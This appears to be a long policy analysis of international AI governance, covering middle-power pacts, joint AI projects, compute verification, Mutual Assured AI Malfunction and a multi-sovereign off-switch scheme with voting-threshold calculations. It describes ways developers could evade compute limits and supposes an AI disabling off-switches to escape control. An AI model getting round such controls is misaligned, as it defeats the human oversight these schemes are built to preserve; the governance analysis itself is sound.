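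In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether federal law could stop a company, Crown Zellerbach, from dumping wood waste in waters inside British Columbia. There was no evidence that the waste had harmed another province. The court still upheld the law by four to three, because the majority regarded marine pollution as a single matter that the provinces could not deal with separately. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli conclude that this test of provincial inability has helped to justify further centralisation, although the court has relied on it less often since.

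A stricter version of the test would require anyone proposing to centralise a decision to identify where harm crosses a border and explain why local measures cannot stop it there. For the pathogen model, harm crosses borders when the weights are copied and when the disease spreads. An ordinary homework rule has no such crossing point. If one update could make the same chatbot manipulate children in thousands of schools, the supplier's duties should be set at a higher level, but schools could still decide about homework.

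It also matters who judges which level should decide. A central body ruling on its own powers will tend to find reasons to extend them, as will a state that wants to keep control of a dangerous laboratory it profits from. A court with judges from both levels might be fairer, though it would need technical advice from people who do not work for the companies or governments involved.

A serious objection from advocates of central control is that a heavy burden of proof could defeat the purpose of the rule, because clear proof that a model can help build a pathogen may arrive only after its release, when it is too late to act. One compromise would be to let the burden depend on how much power the centre seeks and for how long. The centre might need only modest evidence to delay the release of one model for 90 days, but much stronger evidence to require a licence for every large training run.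 Renewals would need a firm limit, because the centre could otherwise turn a series of 90-day delays into a permanent ban.

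## Proposed AI pacts among middle powers

Middle powers are states with real economic or technical weight that are not superpowers, such as Canada, France, Japan and India. They have a lot to lose if a superpower can dictate to them, and none is likely to reach the front of AI development alone. Researchers have proposed two kinds of pact for them. One would stop anybody from building superintelligence, and the other would let members build advanced AI together.

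### Carney's choice

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the general case for such pacts at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, described "a rupture, not a transition" in world politics. He said great powers had begun to use tariffs, payment systems and supply chains to coerce countries that depended on them. Canada and others had long known that the strongest states exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them. They had accepted this because American hegemony also gave them open sea lanes and a stable financial system, but in his view that bargain no longer worked.

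Carney argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a hegemon does so from weakness and ends up competing with other middle powers to be the most accommodating. He called this "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination" and said these countries should combine instead. On AI, he said only that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the companies that run the largest data centres.

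Carney's worry is close to Pettit's, since a government can remain formally independent while having to guess what a stronger one will tolerate. He proposed "variable geometry", with a different coalition for each issue, rather than a confederation. Canada can start such coalitions quickly because its partners need to agree with it on only one issue. But they are also easy to leave, and a hegemon can use trade to pressure a country over AI.

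Five months later, the United States gave middle powers a reason to worry. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that a US export-control directive required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A foreign hospital that relied on them would have lost access even if its country had no dispute with Anthropic or the United States.

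### A pact to prevent superintelligence

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement that could begin without either superpower. It assumes that whoever first automates AI research might gain an ever-growing lead and could eventually overpower everyone else. A middle power that can neither win this race nor stop it may have to take the "Vassal's Wager", allying itself with a superpower in the hope that the winner will respect its sovereignty. Even with a loyal ally, the wager would fail if that ally lost control of its own AI.

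Any group of states could found the pact, but it would take effect only once the signatories together had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could show that it was willing to join without provoking a superpower or taking on much of the burden.

The population requirement is the harder one to meet. The European Union and the United Kingdom together produce about a fifth of the world's output, but even with Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, they would have only about 9% of its people. Adding India would raise that to about 27%. Without India, the group would need nearly 900 million more people to meet the requirement, roughly the combined population of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. India could therefore bargain hard over the terms, and it has ties to Washington to protect.

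Members would first have to accept inspections under a separate verification framework, such as Articles IV to IX of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI. That agreement starts with the United States and China in charge, whereas the middle-power pact is a plan for pressing both countries to join.

Members would also control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it bars members from selling the most dangerous chemicals on its lists to countries that have not joined. The import limits would probably hurt members most at first. A country whose hospitals run on an American model might have to replace it. The pact could therefore cause the disruption that members feared from a foreign supplier, though they could choose the date and prepare for it.

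The members would agree in advance on a series of red lines for AI research and on a response to the crossing of each. As a country outside the framework did more dangerous work, they would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. They would act at the same time, so that the target knew what to expect and could not easily single out one member for retaliation.

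If these measures failed, members could treat extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves against it. This is the weakest clause in the pact. The United Nations Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments that accept some right to act earlier would not extend it to a research programme. Both superpowers also have nuclear weapons. MIRI's agreement allows attacks as a last resort too, but both superpowers would already support that agreement.

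The pact is supposed to grow because staying out does a country more harm as more of the others join. Eventually each superpower might see that it could badly weaken the other by joining first, and that whichever stayed out would face nearly the whole world. This mechanism is plausible for small countries, but whether it would work on a superpower depends on how close that superpower thinks superintelligence is. If American or Chinese leaders expected to have it in two to five years, they might accept enormous losses for a chance at a permanent advantage, and the proposal acknowledges that even full isolation might then fail.

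The pact would also need some control over the superpowers' supply of computing hardware. MIRI argues separately that a ban can work without every country if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Among the middle powers, the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. But American companies design most AI chips and run the biggest clouds, and an embargo would not remove the chips already in their data centres. A middle-power coalition could probably slow a superpower's programme over several years, but it could not stop one that was a few months from success.

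Franklin (2026) suggests a gentler approach. Middle powers could set mandatory safety and incident-reporting rules for every AI company that sells in their territory, and rely on companies to comply because they want to reach those customers. Middle powers could also talk to China, which may trust European governments more now that those governments have fallen out with Washington. Franklin admits that this takes some optimism. The rules would also bind only companies that want to sell in those markets, so they would not cover a laboratory that developed a dangerous model solely for its own use.

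### Three plans for building AI together

Proposals for joint AI development respond more to the fear of dependence than to the fear of extinction. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes the risks a country without its own leading models faces whether or not it uses foreign ones. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, their owners can copy its data, degrade the service or cut it off. If it avoids them, its economy and armed forces may fall behind. Early in 2026, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposed an EU-led club of AI powers in *Capability club*. Brookings, an American think tank, published a plan centred on industry that September.

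| | Abecassis and colleagues | ECFR | Brookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | "Bridge powers" with strong AI resources; no list | EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea | Europe, Japan and South Korea; others could follow |
| Funding | Money, computing power, data or staff from members; no total | Partners pay for access to EU facilities and open their own | Several hundred billion dollars over several years |
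| Governance | Member states oversee managers who run the work | EU-led club; common rules might come later | Supermajority for major allocations; experts decide technical matters |
| Technical goal | General-purpose models at or near the frontier | New routes to frontier AI, for example through robotics | AI for industry and critical infrastructure |

Abecassis and colleagues base their case for pooling on the difference between training a model and running it. The cost of running it rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Training costs the same however many people use the result. If a training programme costs $6 billion, six equal partners would each pay $1 billion for a model that one country alone would have to fund in full.

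The pact's proponents would build only a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, so that enough good researchers work in the same place. Licences might go to all members equally or in proportion to what each contributed. The proponents want to avoid the slow consensus that has held back other joint projects, but they leave the voting rule to the founders. They also think that members with different interests would find it hard to agree on withholding the technology from others, so a shared model would spread more widely than one owned by a single state. Wider access would reduce the danger of domination, but it might be a disadvantage if the model was dangerous.

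Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This is less encouraging than it looks, because the count includes anyone who grew up in France or India and has worked in California ever since. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a well-funded project with an ethical purpose would bring many of these people home, but they do not estimate how many of the 87 it could recruit.

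Brookings doubts that middle powers should try to build another general-purpose model. Chinese companies already give away models close to the frontier, so a coalition could spend a great deal on something its members could have had almost free. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a free model is a poor foundation for defence or public services, because its licence may forbid some uses and governments may stop companies from releasing future models that could help people make weapons. Both arguments have some merit, since a country can keep running a model it has already downloaded as a fallback but has no guarantee of getting newer ones.

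Brookings therefore wants the coalition to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and similar systems, where buyers care about who controls the software as well as the price. Competing on price in ordinary factories would be hopeless, because China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The coalition would begin with Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and machinery, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested. Members would share training runs and test facilities but build their own applications.

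### Money, votes and chips

None of the three plans closes the spending gap. Brookings puts the most plausible European and national funds in the tens of billions of dollars, far short of the several hundred billion its plan needs, while five American companies may spend over $700 billion in 2026. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the coalition doesn't need to match this spending, and point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the leaders with much less money. But following closely is cheaper than leading, partly because others have already shown what works. Their plan also calls for strategic bets on new methods, which can fail.

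Government purchasing is a more promising source of money. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. One per cent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", large data centres for training models. Brookings proposes that governments commit a fixed share of spending in certain categories to the coalition's suppliers, and let Japanese and South Korean firms compete for public contracts in Europe and European firms compete for them in Japan and South Korea. World Trade Organization rules limit such preferences, so governments would have to rely on the security exceptions.

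Brookings proposes a supermajority rule to stop any one member from dominating the coalition or blocking decisions to extract concessions. Whether the rule would work depends on how the members count votes. If Europe, Japan and South Korea had one vote each, any two could pass a decision under a two-thirds rule. If votes were weighted by the size of each economy and Europe voted as a bloc, Europe would have about three-quarters of the total and could decide everything alone. Brookings also wants rights to match contributions, which would push the coalition towards weighted voting.

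The coalition would also remain subject to American control of chips. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that computing power in practice means American-designed processors. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of them, all from Nvidia. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips, supporting Japanese and South Korean manufacturers, and training smaller models that need less hardware. Like the fallback model in the hospital example, these measures give a government time. With two years of spare chips, it can refuse an American demand without its services stopping, but it will eventually need new ones.

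The United States also needs chipmaking supplies from its partners, and the preventive pact would use some of those supplies as a weapon. Brookings thinks that using them this way would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid, and that mutual dependence should instead encourage restraint on both sides. The same governments would struggle to pursue both strategies, because Washington would have little reason to trust a promise of restraint from countries that had also agreed to an embargo.

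### CERN and Airbus

Advocates of joint development often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as proof that countries can build something together that none could afford alone. Twelve states founded it in 1954, and it has become one of the best laboratories in the world. Member states contribute according to national income and have one vote each on its council. ECFR mentions a "CERN for AI", and Abecassis and colleagues borrow CERN's system of contributions.

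The comparison with CERN is useful for sharing costs but for little else. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and keep out of military work. A joint AI project would have to protect trade secrets and model weights, and some members would want it for defence. CERN also sells nothing, so its members do not fight over whose companies will profit from a discovery. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, but the machine did not start up until 2008. Frontier AI models go out of date in months, and Abecassis and colleagues accept that a partnership would have to move much faster than its precedents.

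CERN's own AI work is very different from these proposals. In October 2026 it agreed to work with Mistral on Flare, a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare, a new AI model*. The partners gave no budget or timetable. Flare should help physicists identify particles, but governments will not depend on it to run public services such as tax collection.

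Airbus is a closer match because it had to sell a product against strong American rivals. France and Germany set up the consortium in 1970, Spain and Britain joined later, and it eventually overtook Boeing. Brookings attributes this to Airbus being a company with its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivery and customers with binding orders. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European attempt to link cloud services. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for, and after years of meetings it had produced no rival to the American cloud companies.

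The contrast is a useful guide to organisation, but the market for AI differs from the market for airliners. An airliner can stay on sale for decades, so Airbus had time to recover from a slow start, and its governments could keep lending it money while it found customers. An AI model released two years late may attract none. Airlines also wanted a second supplier to keep Boeing's prices down, whereas buyers of AI can already choose among several American and Chinese companies.

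Airbus never became independent of the United States. Its first airliner flew with American engines, and its planes still contain many American parts, so it needed American licences to deliver the 100 aircraft that Iran's national airline ordered in 2016. Washington withdrew the licences in 2018, when only three had arrived. Airbus gave Europe a profitable industry and gave airlines a choice of supplier, but Europe still could not decide for itself whom to sell to. A successful AI consortium built on Nvidia chips could end up in the same position.

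### The offer of a separate deal

A superpower can break up a coalition by buying off its members one at a time. Suppose six countries share the $30 billion cost of a joint project that is worth $8 billion to each. Each pays $5 billion and gains $3 billion. The United States then offers one of them access to American models on terms worth $5 billion, and the country accepts. The remaining five now pay $6 billion each and gain only $2 billion. If another leaves, the last four gain half a billion each, and a third departure would make the project a loss for everyone still in it. Once the project has collapsed, the United States can offer all six much worse terms.

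Threats work the same way as offers. Semafor's *Middle powers chart new alliances, pivoting from US and China* (2026) points out that Europe still relies on American security guarantees, and many countries need China as a supplier and customer. Donald Trump has suggested a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada makes a major trade deal with China. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter telling countries they could not combine membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain grouping, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Nobody outside the department knew whether the letter would be sent, but its wording could cover a coalition that had nothing to do with China.

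Some think middle powers should take the deal and negotiate good terms. Forethought has published a plan that assumes American companies will probably build superintelligence first. It advises Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States against China, and to bargain using America's need for their help. This fits the present distribution of power better than the other plans. But their leverage may disappear once the United States has won, so these countries would have to secure promises that the United States could not break afterwards. ECFR cites Britain as a warning, because the United States used its technological dominance to demand concessions from Britain on trade and regulation despite their "special relationship".

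Brookings tries to soften the choice by letting members keep their partnerships with American and Chinese firms, provided they do not divert shared assets or undermine the coalition's security. In the example, a country could then accept the American offer and stay in the project. It would still have a reason to contribute less, so Brookings makes access depend on continued contributions. The preventive pact cannot be this permissive, because a member that keeps trading with a superpower weakens the embargo. The pact's first version included no specific measure to stop members from making separate deals. Heavy penalties for defecting might help, but governments that truly feared superintelligence would need them least, and the others might refuse to sign.

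### One more racer

The two kinds of pact also conflict. A coalition that reached the frontier would be one more group able to build superintelligence, and might cross a preventive pact's red lines. Franklin argues that if the United States won the race, China would probably speed up in a desperate attempt to catch up, and that such rushed development is about the worst case for safety. A middle-power project that had fallen behind, with angry taxpayers and a shrinking budget, could face the same pressure to rush.

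In the earlier example, two states with a 1% annual chance each of building a dangerous system had an 18% chance between them over ten years. A third state with the same annual chance raises the total to 26%. If the third state is twice as careful, with a 0.5% annual chance, the total is 22%. To keep the total at 18%, it would have to persuade the other two to cut their annual chances from 1% to 0.75% each.

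Abecassis and colleagues think the project could have that kind of influence. They say it would compete for researchers by being more responsible than private laboratories, and would give its members a stronger voice in negotiations on global rules. This is possible, but rivals might equally respond to a new competitor by speeding up. That objection is weaker against the Brookings plan, because a model that controls a port crane or a water system adds little to the race for superintelligence. A joint project could also develop and publish safety methods, which would help the leaders reduce their risks without giving them another rival.

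### What governments have agreed

The agreements middle powers had reached by late 2026 were much more modest than either kind of pact, and most of the practical ones involved Canada. On 14 February, Canada signed a declaration of intent with Germany on computing infrastructure, research and skills, and the two countries launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their strategic dependence, according to Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le Canada et l'Allemagne signent une déclaration d'intention commune* (2026).

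Later in the year, Canada committed up to C$150 million and Germany up to €100 million to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montréal founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) describes the laboratory's aim as AI that can understand and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero is the closest example so far of a joint project that improves safety without adding another competitor to the AI race. However, the two commitments together are well below the $1 billion or more that Abecassis and colleagues, including Bengio, projected a single leading training run would cost in 2026. The Canadian AI company Cohere also agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, and the Canadian government took a stake in Cohere.

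At a summit in Montréal, Canada became the 39th country to join EuroHPC, through which European countries buy and share supercomputers. BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reported that Canadian researchers and companies can now apply to use JUPITER, a large machine in Germany. They should also get access to the EU's gigafactories once those open. This resembles the exchange ECFR had proposed, and Canada may add its own public supercomputer to the network. Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* cites Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who regards shared computing as one of the most obvious short-term steps for middle powers. He adds that Canada and Europe still depend on the United States, where companies are building far larger clusters.

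Governments have also found it easier to discuss common rules than ECFR expected. It had advised starting with development because most middle powers cared more about innovation than regulation. But in September 2026, leaders of about twenty countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Norway and Finland led the initiative, and the signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called the statement "just a call to action" and noted that Britain had not signed it, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised to lead work on a global agreement.

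A smaller group went further, at least in writing. Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris call for AI safety and security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter more than those of most governments because these companies build some of the models in question, but both companies remain subject to orders from the American government.

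Canada has also proposed a "technology stability board" for AI, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in the main economies. The financial board makes recommendations but cannot force countries to follow them. A similar board for AI might spread good testing rules among willing governments, but it would not give them the power over superpowers that the preventive pact is meant to provide.

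In November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in setting up an AI defence centre to share good practice and anticipate advances, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense center* (2026). That month Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had signed the September call for oversight, also signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, according to A News. They evidently see no need yet to choose between the two documents, neither of which requires them to.

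## Proposals for joint control of computing power

The agreements middle powers have signed so far give nobody the means to stop a dangerous training run. Most proposals for stopping one start with computing power, because chips are much easier to control than ideas or software. A researcher can take a better training method abroad in her head, and anyone with a finished model can copy it in minutes. But training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and as much electricity as a town uses.

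### Few makers, large sites, countable chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls chips a strong point of control because they are highly specialised, come from a few suppliers and can be withheld. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre by supervising a few plants. This may become harder as China builds up its own chip industry.

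Joint control would involve ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, preventing misuse at those sites, and finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain feasible, since inspectors would know where to look and could, in the worst case, halt production or cut the power. Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. Using public sources, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but have matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Even a more thorough search might leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

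Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The table shows what an outsider would see at sites of different sizes, and how quickly each could reach the training limits that MIRI and Forethought proposed. The times are based on an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak.

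| Size of site | What an outsider sees | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit) | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP (Forethought's limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s, 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 H100s, 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 790 years |

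A strict limit is therefore much harder to enforce than a loose one. All three sites far exceed MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s, so they would be illegal if undeclared, but inspectors would still have to find them.

### Ways around a limit on chips

Better algorithms make that search harder every year. If they improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a job that takes 10,000 chips now would move from the top row of the table to the bottom in about four years.

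Developers can also take shortcuts that need less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the original computation. MIRI's draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, a tenth of its limit for new models.

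A developer may also spread training over many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several of their own data centres from volunteers who train a model together over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Governments could probably still monitor such a run, because each site would be enormous and the company would need dedicated cables to connect them.

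Training over the internet would be harder to monitor, but it is much less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with ordinary methods and home connections, a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take 5,000 years to train, because the computers would have to exchange updates after every step. Newer methods let each computer work alone for up to 500 steps and then send a compressed update. The resulting model is somewhat worse, and the gap in quality grows with the number of computers. With 10,000 computers, a run might need six times as much computation as it would in one data centre.

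By the end of 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation behind leading models. Their computation was growing 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for leading models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough hardware to catch up before 2030, but they would need much less hardware to exceed a strict limit on computation. The largest active network Epoch AI found could perform nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, which is almost eight times MIRI's limit. The same network would need 35 years to reach Forethought's limit.

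Developers can also use more computation each time a model runs, without retraining it, by letting it reason for longer or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. If a model solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is over 99%, although the user still has to recognise the right answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that this can bring a model up to the level of the leaders without extra training, so a limit on training would not prevent it. To control this as well, an authority would have to supervise the data centres that run AI models in addition to those that train them.

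*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replies that it will probably be enough to control whatever systems are strongest at the time. This is a good reply when the danger is domination, which depends on how far one state is ahead of the others. A hidden group that reaches last year's level can hardly dictate to countries that have this year's. The reply is much weaker when the danger is a pandemic, because a model that can help somebody start one remains dangerous after better models exist, unless defences have improved.

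### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most discussed plan for preventing domination by controlling compute is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the plan. Its name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

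As Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out, the argument starts with a forecast. Great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to have superintelligence to itself, and will use force to prevent it. They need no treaty for this. They already spy on one another, and data centres are hard to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to turn this impulse into a predictable sequence:

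1. States watch one another's AI projects, at first mainly through espionage.
2. They say which activities they would regard as a threat and how they might respond.
3. If a rival goes ahead anyway, they begin with covert sabotage, for example by quietly spoiling a training run.
4. If that fails, they move to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power supply.
5. As a last resort, they fire missiles at the data centres and power stations, or threaten something else the rival values.

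Other measures are meant to make the sequence less dangerous. States would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and they would not fortify the data centres. Later they could add inspections and off-switches under joint control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for sabotage of this kind.

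MAIM is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. AI research has no equally obvious point at which help from AI becomes a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work even if the red line is vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. But blacking out a country is a distinct act that everyone would notice, whereas a laboratory could hand its research over to AI gradually.

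The comparison with nuclear weapons has a deeper difficulty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike with the formula

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here V is how much victory must be worth before an attack is worthwhile, I is the cost of attacking, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, and D is the damage if they survive and the enemy retaliates. With I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 100, victory must be worth 102, or 1,002 if retaliation is ten times as destructive. Fear of catastrophe therefore discourages attack. In a race for superintelligence, the loser may have no means of retaliating, and a state that holds back is still exposed to whatever its rival builds, so fear of catastrophe gives it no reason to wait.

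Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because rivals would act before anyone had won. This is a fair answer, but it requires rivals to see the danger in time. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that with better monitoring states could agree on an earlier threshold for acting. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also asks whether outsiders can observe and interrupt any stage of AI progress early enough to matter.

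Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, object that a state threatened with sabotage might as well defy the threat, since it would lose its AI programme either way. But obeying would not mean giving up everything. A state that stopped short of a recursion could keep its data centres and sell ordinary AI services, both of which it might lose if it went further. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down.

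MAIM offers least to countries that cannot take part. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's projects and be able to sabotage them. A few states with large intelligence services meet those conditions, but countries such as Norway and Kenya do not. Smaller countries would benefit if the United States and China deterred each other, but only until one of the two decided to make a deal at the smaller countries' expense.

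### A common body that its members can halt

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) would extend the power to halt AI to many more states. It combines MAIM with a strong international organisation, which would hold most of the world's frontier compute at a few monitored sites. Its sole author posted the proposal on an internet forum and is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

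AI research above a compute limit could take place only at the organisation's sites, and the limit would fall as algorithms improved. Scientists there would develop AI that they could show to be safe, and member states would use it for approved purposes on computers that the organisation tracked. Quotas would eventually divide computing power partly by population and need, so that the present leaders would not keep their advantage permanently. The executive would start with wide powers to act quickly, like the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, which ran a common market in coal and steel for six countries from the 1950s. Its role would later become mostly monitoring as members took back more of the computing power.

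An organisation like this could dominate everybody. The proposal therefore divides the power to stop things between the organisation and its members, so that each can act without the other.

| Who acts | What they can stop | Whose consent they need |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | A member's use of the most advanced models, after a minor violation | A relatively small share of members |
| The organisation | A member's use of all advanced models, after a serious violation | A larger share |
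| The organisation | Part of a member's general computing power, in the gravest cases | A broad consensus |
| Members together | Any data centre, including the organisation's own, through remote off-switches | About 30% of members, or possibly more |
| A single state with suitable weapons | Any data centre, by force | Nobody's |

The organisation would normally act first, since it could punish a violation by cutting off a service. Members would use the off-switches if it failed to act, if it became the danger itself, or if a state seized the hardware on its territory. A large enough minority could also vote to pause AI development over the organisation's opposition. Missile strikes would be the last resort. They are supposed to work even if somebody has captured the organisation and disabled the switches, which is why the author wants the sites to be remote and exposed.

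Members would also have more ordinary checks. They would appoint the leaders for fixed terms, a parliament could dismiss the executive, and national officials would watch its work continuously. The organisation itself could use advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and developing defences.

The design resembles Deudney's negarchy because the common body holds most of the power to act, while the members hold the power to prevent action. It also avoids one weakness of Madison's militias as a model for AI. Many weak AI systems may be unable to outthink a strong one, but a weak state does not need to outthink it to cut the power to the building where it runs. This protection would last only until the AI, or whoever controlled it, could disable the switches and shoot down the missiles. Members would have to act before then and might not know when that moment was near.

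The members would also not be fully equal. Every country could join in using the off-switches, but only a few could destroy a distant data centre on their own, so France could threaten the organisation alone while Belgium would need partners. Every hospital that ran on the organisation's models would also depend on a single supplier, at least until members regained enough computing power to run their own fallback.

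### How many members should have to agree

The protection off-switches provide depends largely on the threshold rule. In a pact of seven members where an action needs the consent of k, the rule can fail in two ways. A harmful action passes if at least k members have been captured, for example by a domestic faction that wants to abuse the system. A sound action fails if fewer than k members consent. Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of being captured and, in a separate test, a 20% chance of refusing a sound action.

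With k = 4, there are 35 ways to choose the four captured members, so the chance of exactly four is 35 × 0.1^4 × 0.9^3, or about 0.26%. Adding the chances of five, six and seven brings the total to 0.27%. The same method gives the rest of the table.

| Consents needed | Chance that captured members can misuse the power | Chance that a sound action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 7 | 15% | 0.04% |
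| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 15% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.0006% | 42% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 79% |

A rule that lets any member act alone almost never leads to deadlock, but somebody can probably abuse it. Unanimity almost rules out abuse but blocks four out of five sound actions. The rules in the middle of the table work much better than either extreme.

The best voting threshold depends on what the members are deciding. If they wrongly approve the training of a dangerous system, they may be unable to undo the damage, whereas wrongly refusing usually loses them time and money. Starting a project should therefore require a high threshold, such as five of seven. Halting one should require a lower threshold, because members can normally restart a project they stopped by mistake but might never recover from one they failed to stop. A threshold of three of seven,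 the smallest number that reaches the 30% in the multi-sovereign strategy, would fail in only about one in 200 cases where a halt was needed.

A low threshold for halting also carries a risk of misuse. If there were an independent 2.6% risk each year that three captured members could misuse the switch, the risk over ten years would be about 23%. The members could limit the harm by letting a halt lapse after 30 days unless four of them renewed it. They could also set separate rules for training and for models already in service, because stopping a training run for a month inconveniences its researchers, but switching off a hospital's software for that long may kill patients.

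Missile strikes fall under the riskiest rule in the table, since one government can launch them alone. If three of the seven members had suitable weapons, the chance that at least one of them was captured would be 27%. This is not the chance of an attack, since a captured government might still hesitate to start a war. But even a carefully chosen threshold for the off-switches would not stop a state with such weapons from destroying the site on its own.

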